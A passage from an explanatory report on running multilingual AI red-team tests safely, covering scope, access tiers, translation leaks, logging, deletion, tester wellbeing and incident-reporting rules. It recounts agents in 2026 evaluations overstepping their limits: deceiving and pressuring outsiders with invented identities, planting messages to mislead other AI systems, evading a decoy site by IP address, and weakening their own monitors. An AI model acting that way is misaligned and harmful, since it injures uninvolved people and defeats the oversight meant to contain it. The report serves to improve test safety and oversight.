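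People can consent to a test without knowing exactly when it will happen. The company in the Swahili example could recruit adults who agree to receive several simulated scams at unknown times over the next three months. The messages would contain harmless links and ask for no real account details, and the company would explain each one soon after the volunteer responded. Volunteers would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the result would understate the danger. A high response rate would therefore be convincing evidence of danger, while a low one would be only weak reassurance.

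A stronger version of the Zurich argument is that criminals and governments can run these campaigns without asking anyone, so defenders stay ignorant if researchers refuse to study the campaigns in the field. This is a reason to cooperate with platforms, which can study the campaigns they catch and set rules for tests of their own defences, but it doesn't justify adding another secret campaign. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They would have refused this particular study, and some of its questions would then have gone unanswered or received less exact answers. That loss is acceptable because the study invented rape survivors to change strangers' opinions.

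### When an evaluation reaches outsiders by accident

The Zurich team meant its comments to reach the public, whereas an AISI evaluation in July 2026 reached outsiders unintentionally. The evaluation, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), compared two simulated computer networks in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to test the models' full capabilities.

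In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Agents also tried to contact other people directly and left instructions meant to mislead other AI systems.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were supposed to be separate tests, but one agent left accounts and messages on the public internet that later agents found and used, so the 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

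The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

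AISI says the models did not escape their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, although Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes them as doing so. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* agrees with AISI that the internet access was deliberate. No barrier had to fail for the output to reach strangers, because the test plan allowed that access.

Other evaluations that summer also reached outsiders. METR found in an August 2026 investigation that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. A second independent tester disclosed further incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples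 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August, the European Commission's AI Office had reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind what stops their models from taking unsanctioned actions.

AISI had good intentions, but by the four questions its test became a deployment when the first agent contacted someone outside the team. The project's maintainer had not agreed to take part. GitHub could remove accounts and files, but nobody could give back the maintainer's time or restore any lost trust in other contributors. The developers had let AISI switch off their filters, but that permission couldn't cover GitHub's rules or the maintainer's interests.

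AISI can't tell when, or how fully, the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, its behaviour might be less alarming as a sign of deception. But the test would be no safer, because an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still harm them.

Testers can lose their jobs for ignoring a scope document, whereas an agent gets only a prompt and a set of tools. AISI hadn't specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge.

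Future prompts should state the limits, since this takes almost no effort. But some agents in the July tests went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. Relying on the prompt would also assume that the system follows instructions, which many evaluations are designed to test. A stopping rule is also little use if the person who has to apply it learns of the action three days later.

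The scope therefore needs to cover the system separately, by listing the accounts, addresses, tools and money it can access. If that list is broader than what the testers may use or do, whoever signs the scope is accepting the risk of a deployment and should ask the four questions about everyone the system can reach. In the invented Swahili test, the ban on contacting outsiders applied only to the testers, but the assistant couldn't send messages anyway. If the company replaced it with an agent that had a working email account, the ban still wouldn't cover the agent, which could email many people in Mombasa before the duty manager found a translator.

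## Controls on testers, test systems and the material produced

The company in the invented Swahili fraud test now wants to know whether its assistant will give dangerous advice about biology in Swahili. A leaked fraud message would add one more scam text to the many in circulation, but a leaked biology answer could be an information hazard, meaning true information that helps someone do harm, and the company couldn't take it back. The biology test therefore needs stricter controls, although the material in both tests passes through the same stages, from a manager's approval to deletion.

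### Sign-off and supervision

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA list ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before each evaluation and want testing to start or resume only when the organization's leaders accept the risk. In the biology test, the manager whose launch date depends on the result shouldn't be the person who decides whether to accept the risk.

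Approval does little good if supervision lapses afterwards. In October 2026, agents in a test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs attacked another organization's website. Trajectory's published account mentions an oversight gap when a manager went on medical leave, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). A sign-off should therefore name a deputy for each person with authority to stop the test. If neither person is available, the test should pause.

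### Vetting and tiered access

Vetting can establish who a tester is, whether she has the skills she claims and whether she has an obvious conflict of interest. It can't show that she will never copy a file. Programmes limit the damage through tiered access, which means that each person can open only the material that her job requires. The invented company might use these tiers:

| Material | Who may open it | When the company deletes it |
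|---|---|---|
| Fraud prompts and replies | All testers and graders | Six months after the fix passes its repeat test |
| Biology prompts and replies | One tester, one Swahili-speaking grader and one biologist | 30 days after the fix passes its repeat test |
| Translations and working notes on biology | The grader and the biologist | The day they finish grading |
| Log of who did what, without the text | Security staff and auditors | After two years |
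| Final report, without harmful details | Managers and auditors | When the company retires the model |

Vetting is harder when few qualified people speak the test language. A company that doubts an applicant for an English biology test can interview someone else, but for a Swahili test it may have only one applicant who understands both the language and the hazard, so rejecting her would mean postponing the test. The company could instead pair a Swahili speaker with a biologist to get both kinds of expertise that the Frontier Model Forum asks for, provided it vets both and lets them discuss each reply. This costs more than hiring one person, but it lets the two check each other's judgment.

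Government institutes could help with the shortage. The Forum suggests that they recruit native-speaking specialists and provide secure systems for sensitive tests. A Kenyan institute might find Swahili-speaking biologists more easily than an American company, although sending them the prompts raises a legal problem.

### Who may legally see a technical prompt

The Forum warns that prompts and technical material may fall under export controls. It names the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, and the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many civilian technologies with military uses. Other countries have similar rules.

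Under both sets of US rules, showing controlled information to a foreign national in the United States can count as an "export", unless the person has permanent residence or a similar protected status. A company may therefore need a licence to email a controlled prompt to a grader in Nairobi or to show it to a Kenyan student in Boston. Information that is already published is generally exempt.

These rules can exclude the people best qualified to do the work, and citizenship is a crude guide to whether someone is trustworthy. The company can reduce the problem by having lawyers sort the prompts before it recruits anyone. Many prompts will probably contain only published information, and a wider group can work on those.

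The replies are harder to classify than the prompts because nobody knows in advance what the model will write. A lawyer can't classify a Swahili reply until someone who reads Swahili has looked at it, and that reader might not be allowed to see it. For the most sensitive prompts, the first reader should therefore be someone who could lawfully see the worst plausible reply. If the company can't find anyone who qualifies, it should leave those prompts out and say so in its report.

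### Isolating the test

The company's assistant has no tools, so isolation mostly means stopping people and ordinary business software from copying the test material. Testers can work through a remote desktop that blocks downloads, printing and pasting into other programs, though someone could still photograph the screen. The company also has to keep the test conversations out of its routine training data and any system that lets other staff search customer chats.

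Agents need stronger barriers. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires and running it on single-use machines. They also recommend limiting the agent to a short allowlist of network addresses and routing all its traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators can also plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

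The agencies want operators to expect that agents will often find mistakes in these barriers, as they did in the Trajectory Labs test. According to Neely, the firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, for benchmark answers that didn't exist, tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back twice. Redirecting a website's name doesn't stop an agent that connects by IP address, but an allowlist enforced at the gateway would have blocked both routes.

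A barrier can also fail when the safe version of a task breaks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy didn't load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. None were processed. If a mock website goes down, the run should end automatically.

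Red teams should test the barriers as well as the model. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the barriers before use, but using AI only where an action outside the scope couldn't harm critical systems. They also want a policy for shutting agents down when monitoring fails, because nobody can then tell whether the agents are behaving well.

### What to log

A useful log records who sent each prompt, which model version replied, who opened the reply and whether anyone exported it. If the log also contains the full text, it becomes another store of harmful content, probably one that many engineers can read. The company can instead number each reply and keep the text in a separate, restricted store. Security staff can then see who opened a reply, and when, without being able to read it.

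An agent shouldn't be able to edit the record of what it did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga says agents have weakened their own monitors. He advises keeping logs out of the agent's reach and treating its account of its actions as a claim to check. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound and applies equally to a tester who might want to hide a mistake.

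### How translation creates more copies

A biologist can read an English reply where it is stored, but if she doesn't read Swahili, someone has to translate a Swahili reply for her. The Forum warns that material can leak through any translator, machine-translation service or annotation platform (a website where graders label text) that the programme hasn't vetted.

A multilingual project can use several outside services. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the public Aya Red-teaming set, for which paid native speakers wrote prompts and translated them into English. The researchers used Google Translate to convert the Hindi prompts from the Latin alphabet into Hindi script. For later training experiments, they used a Cohere model to write variations on some prompts and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of replies.

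*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 languages and describes translating English prompts with Google Translate or a language model, refining them with a language model and having people revise the results. The team also sent some of the tested models' replies to OpenAI's moderation service for grading. They were building the set for publication, so they had little reason to hide the prompts. A company that used the same process for a secret biology test would be showing its material to several other companies.

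The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who handle the material. If each handler independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, with three handlers and 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%, with seven. The 1% is invented, and one careless contractor may be far more dangerous than six careful ones, but removing unnecessary handlers is often easier than making each handler safer.

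The company could avoid sending the material to an outside service by running a translation model on its own machines, though the translations may be worse. Aakanksha and colleagues used NLLB, a downloadable model, to translate their general-purpose training data. In samples that Ning and colleagues checked, plain translation by a language model contained errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. Their full process reduced the error rates to 12% and 3%. Even a 12% error rate matters if a mistranslated quantity makes a dangerous answer look harmless.

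Splitting a reply among several translators would keep any one of them from seeing all of it, but each would lose context needed for an accurate translation. For the most dangerous replies, it is probably best for the Swahili speaker to translate aloud while the biologist asks questions, so that there is no written translation to steal. This is slow, and a later auditor would have to repeat the work, so it suits a test with a few dozen sensitive replies better than one with thousands.

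### Storage and deletion

Encrypted storage protects the material against disk theft and server break-ins, but not against a grader who is allowed to open the file, so the tiers and the log still matter.

Deleting test material is hard because copies end up in backups, email attachments and graders' notes. Translators' software often saves each sentence with its translation so it can suggest the same wording in a later job, perhaps for another client. The contract should require translators to switch that feature off. For backups, the company can encrypt each test with a separate key and destroy the key at the end, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable.

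But early deletion can destroy evidence. The TechRadar article lists several long delays in 2026. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed any of these incidents.

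The invented schedule therefore keeps the log for two years and the biology replies for a much shorter time. An investigator can usually learn who opened a reply, and when, without the reply. If the company discovers an incident, it should suspend deletion until the investigation ends, including the automatic wiping of single-use machines. The three agencies recommend preserving model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires.

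GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, developers decide how much evidence of their own mistakes to keep. NIST plans to examine how logging and evidence practices should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Reporting incidents and auditing the test

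The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action without instruction and compromises the operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies want organizations to notify the government and the people affected, and to tell the public where appropriate.

The "uninstructed" condition in the federal definition of a control incident is awkward for red-teaming. The definition treats an agent's action as instructed if an attacker's prompt directed it, and writing such prompts is a red-team tester's job. If a tester tricks an agent into emailing a stranger in a test that was supposed to have no working email, the event may fall outside the definition even though the stranger receives the message. The definition also doesn't cover a grader who loses a laptop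 full of replies. A red-team programme should count any unauthorized contact with outsiders and any loss of material as an incident, whatever the cause.

Reporting works only if people are willing to admit mistakes. GovAI recommends testing safe harbors that encourage developers to report early and candidly. A programme can apply this idea to its own staff by promising not to punish a tester who promptly reports that she pasted a reply into the wrong window. A tester who hides such a mistake should still face consequences.

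An auditor who wasn't involved in the test should later compare the log with the scope. Checking a sample may not be enough. If five of 500 file openings were unauthorized and the auditor examines 50 at random, she has only about a 41% chance of finding any of the five. She could check every opening of a biology reply, since there will be few, and sample the fraud replies. She also needs to ask the translators what they kept, because the company's log won't show copies on their computers.

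Neely reports that Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators after the Trajectory incident: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Consent matters most where a test might reach someone else's website, because it would give the owner a chance to refuse, though it wouldn't make the agents behave better.

### Harm to testers and graders

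Few studies directly measure how red-teaming affects testers, so much of the evidence comes from similar jobs. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which US content moderators said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't establish how common the damage was. In January 2023, Time magazine reported on Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. The four workers it interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally and that the counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed.

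Those workers read harmful text that other people had written. Red-team testers also have to invent it, often by imagining what an abuser or a fraudster would want. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge in their account of OpenAI's testing that this can cause psychological harm. The harm may be worse for testers who belong to the group being attacked in the text. A programme testing for hatred against a minority usually needs readers who know the minority's language, and many of those readers will belong to the minority themselves.

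The Forum lists annotators' wellbeing as a consideration in choosing how to collect test data, and asks programmes to plan protections for graders' safety. It doesn't specify which ones. Some are fairly obvious, such as a description of the material before anyone agrees to the work, the right to refuse particular categories, limits on daily exposure and counselling during paid hours. Paying by the item is a bad idea because it rewards people for skipping breaks.

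All of this is harder when one person covers a whole language. The extended Swahili fraud test, which covers three varieties of the language, could require 102 hours of reading. At a limit of two hours a day, three readers would finish in 17 working days, but one reader would need 51. A company with only one reader and a launch in a month will be tempted to raise the limit.

Her right to stop is also weaker in practice, because she knows that she is the only Swahili grader and that the Swahili test will end if she leaves, whereas an English grader would be replaced. The company should decide beforehand that it will publish an incomplete result or delay the launch if she leaves, and tell her so. Counselling may also be difficult to arrange, because her confidentiality agreement may stop her from describing what upset her, and few counsellors may speak her preferred language. The agreement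 should let her talk to a counsellor about the material in general terms.

Anonymity protects graders less when their language has few speakers. Replacing names with numbers is useful when there are 20 graders, but if the report mentions one grader from a small community, her neighbours may be able to guess who she is. That could be dangerous for her if she marked a political group's slogan as incitement.

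Programmes can also reduce how much people have to read. For prompts in the most severe category, Ning and colleagues checked only whether the model refused. Their automated check would spare graders from reading the answers, but it would not show whether the answers would have worked. For lesser harms, an automated judge can remove the plain refusals first. A person should still read a sample of what it removed, because automated judges have missed many harmful replies in some languages.

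### Whether to publish the prompts

Aakanksha and colleagues released 7,419 prompts in eight languages, and Ning and colleagues released about 45,000 entries in 12 languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that keeping tests private is increasingly standard for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The public sets mostly concern more ordinary harms, which makes these positions easier to reconcile. The dispute is over how far secrecy should extend beyond weapons.

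Publishing test prompts lets other people find mistakes in them. Zhang and colleagues could catch the mistranslated request about car theft because they had the prompts. If a company keeps its Swahili prompts secret and reports a 2% failure rate, outsiders can't tell whether the assistant is safe or the translations are poor.

Open sets also help developers who can't afford to build their own, which matters most in languages with few tests. Native speakers labelled 34% of Aya's prompts as local harms, which an outsider needs cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. In training experiments based partly on the Aya prompts, Aakanksha and colleagues cut one model's rate of harmful replies by 54.7%. A private set might have helped only one company make a similar improvement.

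One objection is that attackers could misuse the prompts. A list of harmful requests in Serbian could save them some effort, but a request for fraud advice contains much less useful information than a good answer would. The objection is much stronger for weapons prompts, because an expert may have to include technical details to make them realistic. The Forum points out that test items can themselves describe attack pathways.

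Publishing a test set can also contaminate it, because developers may train on it, deliberately or because their software collected it from the web. The model can then learn to refuse those particular prompts without becoming much safer. Keeping the set private in one language doesn't necessarily prevent this. Most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, according to the Forum. A model that has seen the English original may therefore already have an advantage on a private Swahili translation.

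A programme can measure whether models have trained on its test prompts by writing 1,000 prompts, publishing a random half and hiding the rest. If a later model fails 4% of the public prompts and 12% of the hidden ones, the gap is too large to be chance, and training on the public half is the most likely explanation. If the company had published every prompt, it would have seen only the lower failure rate. Every test sends the hidden prompts through someone's servers, so they still need replacing from time to time, and the Forum recommends regular refreshes for this reason.

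Publishing part of the prompt set and keeping the rest private is probably the best policy for fraud, bias and most other everyday harms. Weapons prompts should stay private, but an independent evaluator should be able to read them and check the translations. The Forum also wants developers to publish datasheets that describe a test's threat model, baseline, cultural assumptions and handling rules without revealing the prompts.

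Publishing the replies requires more caution and sometimes additional permission. Cohere's terms forbid using its model's outputs to train other models, and Aakanksha and colleagues needed a special exception even though they worked for Cohere or its research arm.

### Which of these controls are compulsory

Most of the controls above are good practice rather than legal requirements. Export controls, contracts, and general laws on privacy and workplace safety are binding, and ministers may attach conditions to authorizations under the UK's testing defence. AI-specific rules vary by jurisdiction.

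| Place | Binding | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and security for the most advanced general-purpose models | The Code of Practice, one way of meeting those duties |
| United States (federal) | Export controls and any cyber-incident reporting law that applies | The three agencies' ten practices |
| California | Reporting of incidents that meet the state's threshold | Wider reporting, mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers |
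| United Kingdom | General laws, with no framework specific to frontier AI | Evaluators' access to models, AI incident reporting and a new regulator |

The EU has the most developed duties. According to an article by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing, so some red-teaming is compulsory. The article doesn't specify which languages providers must test.

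The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, but companies benefit from signing because regulators will presume that those that follow it comply with the Act. The safety chapter covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These measures mainly protect the model, so a company could guard its weights closely and still let a translator keep harmful replies on a home computer.

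The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice kept a requirement for independent external evaluation despite earlier talk of removing it, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Kris Yotam's wiki) describes two exemptions, one for a model that is similarly safe to one already shown to comply and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second could matter for languages with few specialists. Some serious incidents must be reported within two days, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (BCLP).

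Reporting rules may not cover what happens in a test. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. California officials said the attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

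California may go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and wider incident reporting. The recommendations aren't law, but the state has already enacted a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, which could eventually make it easier to find someone qualified to check a red team's records.

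The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own proposals on the same day. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal powers over model access, weak controls on containment and no mandatory incident reporting. The UK AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation for access, which doesn't guarantee that a developer will disclose an incident either.

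The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, support their safety claims with evidence and report incidents. The committee considers the lack of mandatory near-miss reporting a weakness. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, so a red team might need to satisfy both the regulator and the developer before running a dangerous evaluation.

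Separating the regulator from the institute makes sense partly because the institute runs its own tests. Its agents contacted outsiders in July, and it would be a poor judge of whether its containment had been adequate. The committee also wants protected channels for whistleblowers, after hearing that contracts can discourage staff from raising concerns. For red-team testers, a confidentiality agreement could protect the prompts but let them tell the regulator that a company ignored their findings.

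The committee's recommendations don't bind the government. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted international agreement on swift incident reporting and independent checks of how developers manage risk, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He plans to pursue this during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, but the committee wants ministers to introduce domestic safeguards without waiting for other countries to agree.
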